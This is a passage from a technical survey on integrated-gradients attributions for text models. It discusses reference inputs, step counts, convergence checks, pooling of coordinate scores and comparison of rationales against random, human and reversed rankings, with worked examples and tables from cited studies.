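Results conflict on which reference gives better rationales. Enguehard found that integrated gradients performed much better with masks than with padding as the reference on three sentiment datasets. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, used a model that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Masks consistently gave the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while zeros, padding and the average embedding were almost equally good. Part of the conflict may come from the tests, since Enguehard describes masking the selected tokens, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues describe removing them. Scores measured from a mask should be best at predicting the effect of inserting a mask.

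### How many steps

Chan and colleagues applied integrated gradients post hoc on SST with nine step counts to measure the benefit of extra steps. In their results below, the convergence gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the sum should equal.

| Steps | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC against gold rationales | Convergence gap | Time relative to 3 steps |
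|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 | 8.07 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.275 | 49.4 | 6.83 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 55.9 | 6.55 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.258 | 0.202 | 57.2 | 4.91 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 0.265 | 0.199 | 57.7 | 2.89 | 12 |
| 70 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 58.1 | 2.50 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.271 | 0.197 | 58.3 | 2.01 | 24 |
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.195 | 58.6 | 0.99 | 118 |
| 1,000 | 0.278 | 0.195 | 58.6 | 0.74 | 237 |

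Comprehensiveness more than doubles between 3 and 50 steps. Going from 50 to 1,000 steps adds only 0.013, which is less than the reported spread of about 0.017, and takes about 20 times as long. Sufficiency hardly changes after 10 steps. Fifty steps is also a common software default, but Chan and colleagues use three in their main experiments because 50 would make training too slow. Their comparison with random and inverted rankings therefore uses a rough version of integrated gradients.

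Other models need more steps before the scores add up to the change in output between the reference input and the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral language models and 1,000 for Qwen.

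The placement of the steps matters as well. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error,

error ≲ ½ Σ |g′(αᵢ)| (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)²,

where g is the quantity being integrated and the αᵢ are the points at which the method evaluates it. With equal spacing, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound. The paper's algorithm instead chooses the positions that make the bound as small as possible, which favours short intervals where g changes quickly.

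### The convergence check

Completeness provides a test of whether the number of steps is large enough:

gap = Σ scores − [F(x) − F(x′)].

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more steps if the gap between the summed attributions and the output difference is large, and they accept a gap of up to 5 per cent of that difference. When the two outputs are nearly equal, the percentage becomes unstable and the raw gap is more informative. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the gap equals the numerical error in the integral for the total.

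The check covers only the sum of the scores. If a programming error swapped the scores of "funny" and "dull" in the toy sentiment model, the gap would still be zero, but "dull" would rank first. Positive and negative numerical errors can also cancel. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a prediction to a transformer's layers, uses a formula whose terms add up exactly for any number of steps, even one. For such a method, a zero gap gives no information about how accurate the individual scores are.

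A large gap does not necessarily mean a bad ranking. When Enguehard raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT model on SST, the gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352 and sufficiency got slightly worse. Aghababaei and colleagues found almost identical deletion scores at 50 steps and above, although the gap kept shrinking until about 300.

A better test for a rationale is to repeat the calculation with more steps and check whether the same tokens rank highest. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies this test to paths through an image network. The completeness gap was below 1 per cent of the output difference even at the lowest step counts, and at 64 steps the top-ranked sets overlapped by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. Such stability shows that the numerical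 error is small, but the ranking still depends on the reference and the path.

### Paths that pass near real words

On a straight line from the reference to a word's embedding, most points belong to no word, and the model never met them in training. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path towards the vocabulary. Their algorithm starts at the word and works back towards the reference:

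1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding space.
2. Choose one as an anchor, either the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in the next step or the one with the most coordinates that need none.
3. Correct every coordinate of the anchor that lies outside the range between the current word and the reference, by moving it to a value just inside that range.
4. Use the corrected vector as the next point on the path, and continue the search from the anchor.

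The corrections keep each coordinate moving in one direction. The attribution multiplies each gradient by the actual distance to the next point because the points are no longer evenly spaced.

Sanyal and Ren used a padding reference and tested three models on three sentiment datasets. They report better results than earlier gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, comprehensiveness on SST rose from 0.248 with the straight line to 0.310 with their method. The careful choice of neighbours accounts for only part of the gain, since anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary also beat the straight line on all three datasets.

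The gain also depends on the reference. When Enguehard used masks instead of padding as the reference, the straight line had higher comprehensiveness than the discretized path in all nine combinations, including 0.445 against 0.384 for DistilBERT on SST. The discretized path may therefore have been compensating for a poor reference.

Sinha Roy and Kundu keep the path closer to the straight line by choosing anchors near evenly spaced points on it. With a mask reference, their method reached 0.389 on the same model and dataset, compared with 0.248 for ordinary integrated gradients. But their SST figures for integrated gradients are identical to Sanyal and Ren's, which used padding, so the comparison mixes the effect of the path with that of the reference. Enguehard's straight line with masks did better than either.

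Bent paths are also harder to integrate along. In Sanyal and Ren's method, requesting more points lengthens the path and increases the gap. Inserting midpoints between existing points instead cut the average gap from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent, but deleting the top-ranked words then affected the model's output slightly less. The size of the gap is disputed. With one round of midpoints, Sanyal and Ren report an average of 3.7 per cent for DistilBERT on SST, while Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median of 33 per cent.

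Even if every position holds something close to a real word, the sentence as a whole may be nonsense. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) raises the same objection for genetic data, where each value on a discretized path is valid but nobody has observed the combination. Enguehard avoids the problem by moving one word at a time and leaving the others in place. The reference for each word is the original text with only that word masked, so the word's coordinate scores add up to

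F(x) − F(x with that word masked).

Apart from numerical error, this score is the effect of masking the word, which can be computed with one forward pass per word and no integral. Like any single-word deletion, it misses words that can stand in for each other, such as "funny" and "hilarious". Enguehard's method had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in seven of nine comparisons, as expected from a score that measures the effect of masking directly. Aghababaei and colleagues found an improvement only in comprehensiveness and only for texts of up to about ten tokens, and the time per text rose from 0.45 to 4.66 seconds.

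Much of the later work on paths concerns images. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews paths that gradually blur a picture or follow a learned surface of realistic pictures, and proposes a path planned in the space of the model's predicted probabilities. Text may have no smooth surface to follow, since *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) finds irregularities in language models' embedding spaces, often at tokens that begin a word or form a fragment of one. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that, for large language models, integrating from a zero reference made its attributions worse and slower, because much of the line lay far from realistic inputs. No curved path has yet shown a clear advantage over a straight line with a well-chosen reference, so the straight line remains the sensible default for classifiers.

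### Pooling the coordinates

If a token's coordinate scores are u₁, …, u_d, the usual pooling rules are

sum = Σ uᵢ, mean = (1/d) Σ uᵢ, L1 norm = Σ |uᵢ|, L2 norm = √(Σ uᵢ²).

The sum and the mean rank tokens in the same order, because every token has the same number of coordinates. Both keep the sign, and the sum also preserves completeness. The norms preserve neither the sign nor completeness.

Suppose a model predicts "positive" and its embeddings have only two coordinates:

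| Token | Coordinate scores | Sum | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plot" | 0.6, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| "charming" | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| "dull" | −0.3, −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The sum ranks "charming" above "plot", but the L2 norm reverses that order and also ranks "dull" above "charming", although "dull" counts against the prediction. In a linear model with a zero reference, setting a token's embedding to zero lowers the output by exactly that token's sum, so "charming", which has the highest sum, is the word whose removal would lower the output most.

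*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) objects that cancellation can give a score of zero to a token that contributed. The two coordinates of "plot" did affect the output, but a rationale concerns whole words, and one coordinate of a word can't be removed from a text without the other. The objection is stronger for nonlinear models, where opposing effects that cancel in the full text may not cancel once other words are removed.

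For the plain gradient, a norm makes more sense than a sum. The gradient's coordinates are rates of change, and adding them gives the effect of raising all the embedding coordinates together, which doesn't correspond to any particular change of word. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) prefers the norm for this reason, but acknowledges that it can't show whether a word counts for or against the class. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists another option, the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is the same as multiplying gradient by input and summing the result.

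Some researchers take the absolute value after summing, as Aghababaei and colleagues do when they rank words. This would put "dull" first in the example. Taking the absolute value is suitable for finding which words moved the output in either direction, but a rationale for "positive" should keep the sign.

### Word pieces and special tokens

Tokenizers split many words into pieces, and highlighting only part of a word is unhelpful. Aghababaei and colleagues add the scores of the pieces, so that the three tokens of "unmotivated" get one score. Adding signed scores leaves the total unchanged. Norms can't cancel, so adding them favours words with many pieces, and an average or a maximum is safer.

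A classifier's input also includes special tokens, such as the one at the front of BERT's input and the separators between sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues left the start and end markers unchanged in the reference for their translation system, so these markers score zero and can't take up places in the rationale. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* does the same for the fixed template around a user's message. The plain gradient has no reference, so anyone using it has to exclude special tokens by hand.

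Further editing can make a highlight easier to read. Aghababaei and colleagues remove scores that oppose the overall prediction, group grammatically linked words so that "not" appears with "lazy", and hide below-average scores. After such changes, a faithfulness test on the raw ranking no longer applies to the highlight.

### Where to cut the ranking

The top-k% rule makes rationales comparable in length, but it always selects k% of the tokens, even if some of them score zero or less. A threshold lets the length vary with the text, but it may need rescaling for each text because a score of 0.1 may be large in a long review and small in a short one. A contiguous span, or unbroken run of tokens, is easier to read but can't combine evidence from two distant sentences.

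In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compared top-k tokens with spans, using sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores rescaled so that higher is better for both. On abstracts of clinical trials, the best span method scored 0.85 on sufficiency and 0.55 on comprehensiveness, and the best top-k method scored 0.43 and 0.80. An intact passage was often enough for the prediction, while scattered tokens covered more of the text the prediction depended on. This pattern was weaker on film reviews and news articles, and reversed on MultiRC.

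They also let the rationale's length vary. For each text, the procedure masks the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a fixed limit, and keeps the length at which the model's output changes most. On three datasets with a limit of 20 per cent, the average rationale shrank to 15 or 16 per cent. For integrated gradients with top-k tokens, sufficiency was 0.8 to 0.9 times its fixed-length value, and comprehensiveness was 0.9 to 1.1 times its fixed-length value across all four datasets. The comparison favours comprehensiveness, because the procedure chooses the length by a very similar measure.

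### A repeatable procedure

1. Run the task model on the full text and choose the logit of the predicted class as the target. Record the model and tokenizer versions, the class and the output.
2. Choose a reference input, keep the special tokens and attention mask unchanged, and run the model on it. Record the reference and its output.
3. Compute integrated gradients along a straight line with 50 steps, then with 100. Keep doubling until the gap is below 5 per cent and the selected tokens stop changing. Record the number of steps, the position of the sampling points and the gap.
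4. Add up the signed coordinate scores for each token, then the token scores for each word. Record any other pooling rule or later editing.
5. Apply a cut-off fixed in advance. Record k or the threshold, whether it counts words or tokens, and how it handles rounding and ties.
6. Repeat the calculation with a second reference, and report both rationales if they differ.
7. Save the text, the code and the unpooled scores, so that another person can try a different pooling rule or cut-off without running the model again.

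## Comparing the rationale with random, human and inverted rankings

A comprehensiveness or sufficiency score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Removing almost any words can lower a model's confidence, so even a random rationale usually scores above zero. The toy sentiment model has four possible one-word rationales, and choosing one at random gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.136 and an average sufficiency of 0.338. "Funny" has a comprehensiveness of 0.547, so only the 0.411 above the random average counts in favor of a ranking that puts it first.

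### Four control rankings

Researchers compare attributions with four kinds of control ranking, which are easy to mix up.

| Control ranking | Where its order comes from | What it means if the attribution scores better |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance | The attribution contains some information about which tokens affect the output |
| Gold rationale | Human marks for the correct label | The attribution predicts the effect of deletions on this model better than a reader's judgement does |
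| Inverse gold | Tokens that humans left unmarked come first | The output depends more on the attribution's top tokens than on words people thought irrelevant |
| Reversed attribution | The attribution's own scores, lowest first | The scores point in the right direction |

Beating a random ranking is a minimum requirement. An attribution could meet it by ranking content words above commas and articles, which requires no information about the particular model.

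The gold rationale is a harder test, because annotators know which words are relevant to the task. An attribution can lose to it or tie with it and still be faithful, since a good sentiment model may well rely on the words that people would mark. In the toy model, both the attribution and a sensible annotator would choose "funny". The comparison is most informative when the model and the annotators rely on different words.

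The inverse gold ranking also doesn't depend on the model. If it scores better than the gold rationale on a fixed model, the model probably relies on words that people consider irrelevant.

A reversed attribution ranking, by contrast, does come from the model. When scores have signs, it starts with the tokens that count most against the prediction. In the toy model that is "dull", with a comprehensiveness of −0.047 and a sufficiency of 0.655. Almost any informative ranking will beat this, so the comparison is mainly useful for catching mistakes such as a flipped sign or the wrong class. It also partly repeats existing scores, because removing the top half of a ranking leaves exactly the words that the reversed ranking would keep. The original's comprehensiveness at k = 50 therefore equals the reversed ranking's sufficiency at k = 50, and both are 0.655 in the toy model.

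### The UNIREX comparison

Chan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with random and human rankings on SST. They did not include a reversed attribution ranking, so "inverse" in their results always means the human marks reversed. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC against gold rationales | Accuracy of the task model (%) |
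|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 | 44.9 | 94.1 ± 0.4 |
| Gold | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 | 100 | 93.8 ± 0.5 |
| Inverse gold | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 | 20.5 | 93.5 ± 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 48.1 | 93.0 ± 0.4 |

Integrated gradients scores best on both faithfulness measures. Chan and colleagues say this is because only integrated gradients uses the task model's inputs, parameters and outputs. Resemblance to human judgement can't explain the result, since integrated gradients matches the gold rationales only slightly better than random scores do. Accuracy differs by about one percentage point across the four rows and is lowest for integrated gradients.

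The results for the human rankings are mixed. Gold is second best on sufficiency and inverse gold is worst, which fits the idea that unmarked words alone do not support a sentiment label. On comprehensiveness, however, inverse gold beats gold by 0.010, a difference much smaller than gold's own spread.

### Four rankings, four task models

Chan and colleagues trained a separate task model for each of the four rankings, with extra loss terms that reward high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency on that ranking's top tokens. Each row of the table therefore describes a different model. The experiment measures how well a model can learn to agree with a given ranking, which is related to, but different from, how well the ranking describes an existing model.

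This training has a large effect. Without it, three-step integrated gradients reached a comprehensiveness of only 0.119 on SST, while random scores reached 0.171 on a model trained to suit them. Integrated gradients without the training still had better sufficiency than random scores with it.

Integrated gradients probably has an additional advantage during training. The task model's gradients change as it trains, so the ranking can adjust to the model while the loss trains the model to agree with the ranking. Gold and random rankings are fixed, so only the model can adjust. This is an inference from how the training works, and Chan and colleagues do not test it. One could test it by computing integrated gradients once, on a finished model, and then training a new model to agree with those fixed scores.

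Ties also complicate the comparison, because gold and inverse gold rationales are binary and give every marked token one score and every unmarked token another. SST sentences average about 17 tokens, so the top 20 per cent is only about three. If annotators marked seven, the scores don't determine which three count as the top ones, and the UNIREX paper does not state a rule for choosing them. In the toy model, an inverse gold ranking would give "very", "film" and "dull" the same score, and its comprehensiveness at k = 25 would be 0.043, 0 or −0.047 depending on which word the software selected. Integrated gradients has graded scores and can put its best token first, so some of its lead over gold may come simply from ranking tokens within the rationale.

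The evidence is also limited to one dataset and three seeds. On comprehensiveness, integrated gradients leads gold by 0.060, and their spreads overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations over the seeds, that lead is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The lead over gold on sufficiency and the lead over random on comprehensiveness are each about three standard errors. The random ranking's AUPRC has a reported spread of 0.00, which suggests that all three runs used the same random scores. In that case, the spread in its faithfulness scores reflects differences in training, not differences between random rankings.

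Chan and colleagues also applied the models trained on SST to five other datasets without further training, which provides a second comparison of integrated gradients with random scores.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.305 |
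| Amazon (sentiment) | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.073 | 0.286 |
| Stormfront (hate speech) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.297 |
| OffenseEval (offensive language) | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.249 |
| SemEval2018 (irony) | 0.069 | 0.124 | 0.096 | 0.258 |

Integrated gradients does better on sufficiency in every case, but random scores do better on comprehensiveness for offensive language and irony. If a model's probability barely changes when tokens are deleted, both measures will be low whatever the ranking. That may have happened here, but it is hard to tell because the two rankings belong to different models.

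### Random rankings on unchanged BERT models

The cleaner design is to train a model normally, freeze it, and score every ranking on it. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) did this with BERT on two groups of three review datasets: SST, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Yelp in one, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments in the other. Each model was tested on its own dataset and the other two in its group, giving 18 pairs of training and test data, 12 of them out of domain.

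They rescaled the deletion scores so that higher is better for both. Write S(r) = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone)) and S(0) for the same quantity when the input is all zeros. Then

normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without r)) / (1 − S(0)).

The denominator is the fall in probability when the whole text is removed. A sufficiency of 0 means the rationale supports the prediction no better than a blank input, and 1 means it supports the prediction as well as the full text. The scores are averages over rationales containing 2, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

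The table below gives each method's average lead over the random ranking across the 18 pairs, and the number of comparisons in which it did no better than the random ranking. Each pair contributes two comparisons, one per measure. Attention scores are the weights with which BERT combines information from different tokens, and scaled attention multiplies each weight by its gradient.

| Method | Lead on sufficiency | Lead on comprehensiveness | At or below random (of 36) |
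|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.06 | 0.06 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 0.02 | 13 |

Integrated gradients almost always beats a random ranking, but not by much. On SST itself, it scores 0.41 on sufficiency, against 0.38 for random, and 0.26 on comprehensiveness, against 0.19. Its one tie is on sufficiency, for the model trained on Yelp and tested on SST. For the model trained on pantry reviews, DeepLIFT does worse than random on both measures on all three test sets. Chrysostomou and Aletras report no spreads for these scores, so a lead of 0.01 in a single pair may well be noise, but a small lead in nearly every pair is less likely to be.

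Integrated gradients is weakest on short rationales, since a few isolated words seldom reproduce a prediction, however well they are chosen. At 2 per cent of the tokens, it beats random on comprehensiveness in all 18 pairs, but on sufficiency it is level with random in 8 and below it in another 3.

The study also shows that raw scores can mislead without a control. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to be less faithful out of domain, where models are less accurate, but the scores often went up. For the model trained on Yelp, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 on SST and 0.23 on IMDB. The random ranking's score also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLIFT's lead was 0.04 on all three datasets. The scores rose because the model was more sensitive to losing words in general on the unfamiliar data.

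Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution out of domain only if it beats a random ranking, and treating a larger lead over random as a sign of greater faithfulness. The first recommendation seems right. The second works for comparing attributions on one model and dataset, but a lead of 0.05 may not mean the same thing for two models that respond differently when tokens are deleted.

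### Language models against 50 random draws

A single random ranking can score unusually well or badly by chance. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each rationale with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens and reports the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the rationale beats. An uninformative rationale should beat about half of them.

Their underlying score is a form of sufficiency. Write s(x) for the model's score on the full text, s(r) for its score when only the rationale survives, and s(∅) for its score on an empty text:

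retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅)).

In the worked example, the full review scores 0.78, the rationale "gorgeous, seductive" scores 0.72 and an empty text scores 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. If 46 of the 50 random sets retain less, the win rate is 92 per cent.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two sentiment datasets (SST-2 and IMDB), e-SNLI and a news-topic dataset, with 500 examples from each. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens ranked highest by either attention or the gradient. When they deleted the remaining tokens, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution. Fourteen of those 18 used the gradient, which is half of all the gradient combinations.

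Some of these failures are clear. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient in Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" and lost to all 50 random sets. But nine of the 18 results lie between 45 and 50 per cent and are probably indistinguishable from chance, since the published 95 per cent intervals extend about five percentage points either way for win rates in the thirties.

The same attribution method can do well on one model and poorly on another. On e-SNLI, the gradient had a win rate of 97.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 29.5 per cent for GPT-2. The win rate also varied with the wording of the prompt. Three versions of the e-SNLI prompt gave GPT-2 win rates of 14.7, 24.0 and 68.6 per cent. GPT-2 was right only about a third of the time with each version, which is chance level for three labels, so its results are a weak guide to models that can do the task.

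Changing how tokens are removed can also reverse the result. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test with a second method, which replaces the unselected tokens with tokens from other examples after filtering out words that indicate a label. For attention in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, it was about 77 per cent with either method. They recommend reporting results from both methods and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the explanation.

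On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a rationale's overlap with the human gold rationale and its win rate against random rankings. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value in all three models. The samples were large enough to detect correlations of about 0.14, so a weaker relationship remains possible. This is another reason not to treat the gold rationale as a ceiling for faithfulness.

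They also tested the written reasoning of ten language models, removing whole steps instead of tokens. They counted a raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 or a win rate above 55 per cent as favourable, though both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The two criteria disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was only 20 per cent, because removing the selected steps did a lot of damage but removing random steps usually did more.

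The evidence on integrated gradients is more limited, because Basu and Chakraborty left it out for models of 7 billion parameters or more, citing memory. They did run it on BERT, where no example in any of five datasets showed a statistically significant advantage over random, but the test had little chance of finding one. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The correction for multiple testing accepts the k-th smallest of 500 p-values only if it is at most k × 0.10/500, so at least 50 examples must reach the minimum before any counts as significant. Consistent with this, the share of examples with a significant advantage is exactly zero in 17 of the 20 combinations of attribution and dataset, and above 10 per cent in the other three.

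### Running the control

A fair comparison uses the same trained task model, the same texts and the same way of removing words, and varies only the choice of tokens. For each text, the random set has to be the same size as the rationale. If the rationale consists of whole words, the random set should too, because deleting pieces of words damages a text in a different way. If the rationale is an unbroken span, the random set should be a span of the same length. The random set should also exclude special tokens that the attribution can't select.

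The number of draws depends on what one wants to know. For an average lead over hundreds of texts, 50 draws per text are plenty, because the luck of individual draws largely cancels out. A verdict on a single text needs more. Basu and Chakraborty calculate

p = (1 + number of random sets that score at least as well) / (M + 1),

where M is the number of draws. Fifty draws can't give a p-value below 0.0196, while 999 can reach 0.001. For short texts, one can skip the sampling and test every set. A 17-token sentence has only 680 possible three-token rationales.

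Basu and Chakraborty count a win only when the rationale scores strictly higher than the random set, so a tie, such as when both contain the same tokens, counts as a loss. In the toy model, "funny" is the best possible one-word rationale, but its expected win rate is only 75 per cent because a random draw also picks "funny" a quarter of the time. Counting a tie as half a win raises this to 87.5 per cent and gives an uninformative ranking an expected win rate of exactly 50 per cent. For gold and inverse gold rationales, ties can be handled similarly by ordering tied tokens at random many times and averaging the scores.

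Win rates don't show the size of the advantage, so the average lead is also worth reporting. The lead for each text is the rationale's score minus the average score of the random sets, or the reverse for sufficiency. A bootstrap interval for the average lead is calculated by resampling the texts with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and recalculating the average a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of these averages. It accounts for the choice of texts but not the randomness of training, so a claim about a type of model also requires testing several separately trained copies.

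Researchers should fix the rationale lengths before seeing the results, because choosing a length afterwards could let them report either a failure or a success. For attention in GPT-2 on German text, Basu and Chakraborty found a win rate of 47.2 per cent with the top 10 per cent of tokens and 66.6 per cent with the top half.

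## Why a ranking computed from the model wins

Chan and colleagues say that integrated gradients outperforms random and human rankings because it has access to the task model's inputs, parameters and outputs. A short calculation shows how this access improves deletion scores. However, experiments with methods that only run the model suggest that a ranking does not need the parameters themselves.

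### The first-order argument

Take a token t with embedding eₜ, and let e′ₜ be the reference embedding that stands for its absence. Write dₜ = eₜ − e′ₜ, and write gₜ for the gradient of the predicted class's logit F with respect to eₜ. Replacing the token by its reference moves the embedding by −dₜ. If the slope at the real input holds for the whole move, then

F(x) − F(x without t) ≈ gₜ · dₜ = aₜ.

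When the reference is all zeros, aₜ is the gradient-times-input score, summed over the token's coordinates. One backward pass therefore estimates the effect of deleting each token on its own.

Most rationales contain several tokens. If the effects of the tokens simply add up, removing a set S lowers the logit by about

F(x) − F(x without S) ≈ Σ aₜ, for t in S.

No set of k tokens can then have a higher total score than the k highest-scoring ones. Any other set leaves out a token that scores at least as high as one it contains, and swapping the two can't lower the sum. For the same reason, the reversed ranking gives the lowest possible sum. A random set includes each of the n tokens with probability k/n, so its sum is on average k/n of the total for all n tokens.

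The attribution's lead over random is therefore k times the gap between the average score of its top k tokens and the average score of all tokens. If the evidence in a text is spread evenly over many words, even a perfect ranking can't beat a random one by much.

As in the toy model earlier, the same ranking is also best on sufficiency, because keeping only the tokens in S lowers the logit by the total score minus the scores in S.

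In the toy sentiment model, the word scores are 3, 0.5, 0 and −1, which sum to 2.5. Removing the word that the attribution ranks first lowers the logit by 3, while removing a random word lowers it by 0.625 on average. Removing the word ranked first in the reversed ranking raises the logit by 1. The table lists the corresponding probabilities, which are used to compute the deletion scores.

| One-word rationale | Logit without it | Comprehensiveness | Logit of the word alone | Sufficiency |
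|---|---|---|---|---|
| "funny" (attribution's choice) | −0.5 | 0.547 | 3 | −0.028 |
| "very" | 2 | 0.043 | 0.5 | 0.302 |
| "film" | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.424 |
| "dull" (reversed ranking's choice) | 3.5 | −0.047 | −1 | 0.655 |
| Average of the four (random choice) | | 0.136 | | 0.338 |

With two classes, the probability always rises with the logit, so the best and worst sets stay the same. The k/n rule doesn't hold exactly for probabilities, because they aren't linear in the logit. Removing the whole text lowers the probability by 0.424, and a quarter of that is 0.106, not 0.136.

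With three or more classes, even the order of the sets can change. Removing a word may lower the predicted class's logit and still raise its probability, if the other logits fall further.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove a similar result for complete rankings in *Back to the Baseline* (2025). They remove the inputs of a linear model one by one, in ranked order, and add up the outputs after each removal. The first input removed is missing from every term of the sum, the second from all but one, and so on, so the sum is smallest when the inputs with the largest contributions are removed first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and single deletions all produce this order if removing an input means setting it to zero.

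### When the effects do not add up

In real networks, however, the slope can change as a token fades out, and the effect of removing one token can depend on which others remain.

Ancona and colleagues show that the exact effect of deleting one input has the same form as gradient times input, but with the gradient averaged along the line where that input alone shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient as all the inputs shrink together. Single deletion therefore gives the exact effect of removing one token, and integrated gradients gives the exact total effect of removing the whole text, but most rationales fall between those lengths.

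Ancona and colleagues saw the difference in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing pixels in the order given by single deletions changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that one white pixel among many matters little alone, but losing several together lowers the score.

Suppose the two words in the toy model interact, so that "very" adds an extra 1 to the logit, on top of its usual 0.5, whenever "funny" is also present. Removing "funny" now lowers the logit by 4, and removing "very" lowers it by 1.5. Gradient times input gives these same two numbers, which add up to 5.5, but removing both words lowers the logit by only 4.5. The sum counts the extra 1 twice. Integrated gradients splits it equally between the words, giving "funny" 3.5 and "very" 1.

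Splitting interactions in half turns out to suit the deletion scores well. Suppose the logit is a quadratic function of the embeddings, so that tokens can interact in pairs but not in larger groups. Then the integrated gradients scores of any set S satisfy

Σ IGₜ = ½ [F(x) − F(x without S)] + ½ [F(S alone) − F(x′)],

where x′ is the reference input. For "funny", this is half of 4 plus half of 3, or 3.5. The first bracket is comprehensiveness on the logit scale, and the second is a constant minus sufficiency on the same scale. The top k tokens by integrated gradients therefore have the highest possible value of comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a rationale of their length. So for this class of models, integrated gradients is the best possible ranking on the two scores combined, even though it may not be the best on either one alone.

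Networks built from ReLUs and attention are not quadratic, and two simple functions show how the ranking can fail. The first is min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1, which is the earlier example of "funny" and "hilarious". Removing either word alone leaves the output unchanged. Gradient times input gives each word 0, but integrated gradients gives each 0.5.

If these are the only two words, every one-word rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0, so no ranking can beat chance. With "charming" added, as in the earlier example, integrated gradients does worse than chance, because removing the word it ranks first has no effect, while removing a random word lowers the output by 0.133 on average.

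The opposite case is min(x₁, x₂), where both inputs are necessary. A phrase such as "not bad", which is praise only if both words are there, works roughly this way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the input (1, 3) with a reference of zeros. Along the straight line between them, x₂ is larger than x₁, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is always 0. Integrated gradients therefore gives all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂, however many steps it uses, even though setting x₂ to zero removes the entire output.

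The Shapley value gives each input half the credit here, and so does the RevealCancel rule that Shrikumar and colleagues added to DeepLIFT for such cases. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two divisions somewhat subjective, but it has a measurable effect on rationales. If a third input independently contributes 0.2, for a total output of 1.2, integrated gradients ranks it above x₂ and selects x₁ and the third input as the two-token rationale. That pair alone keeps an output of only 0.2, while a random pair keeps 0.47 on average.

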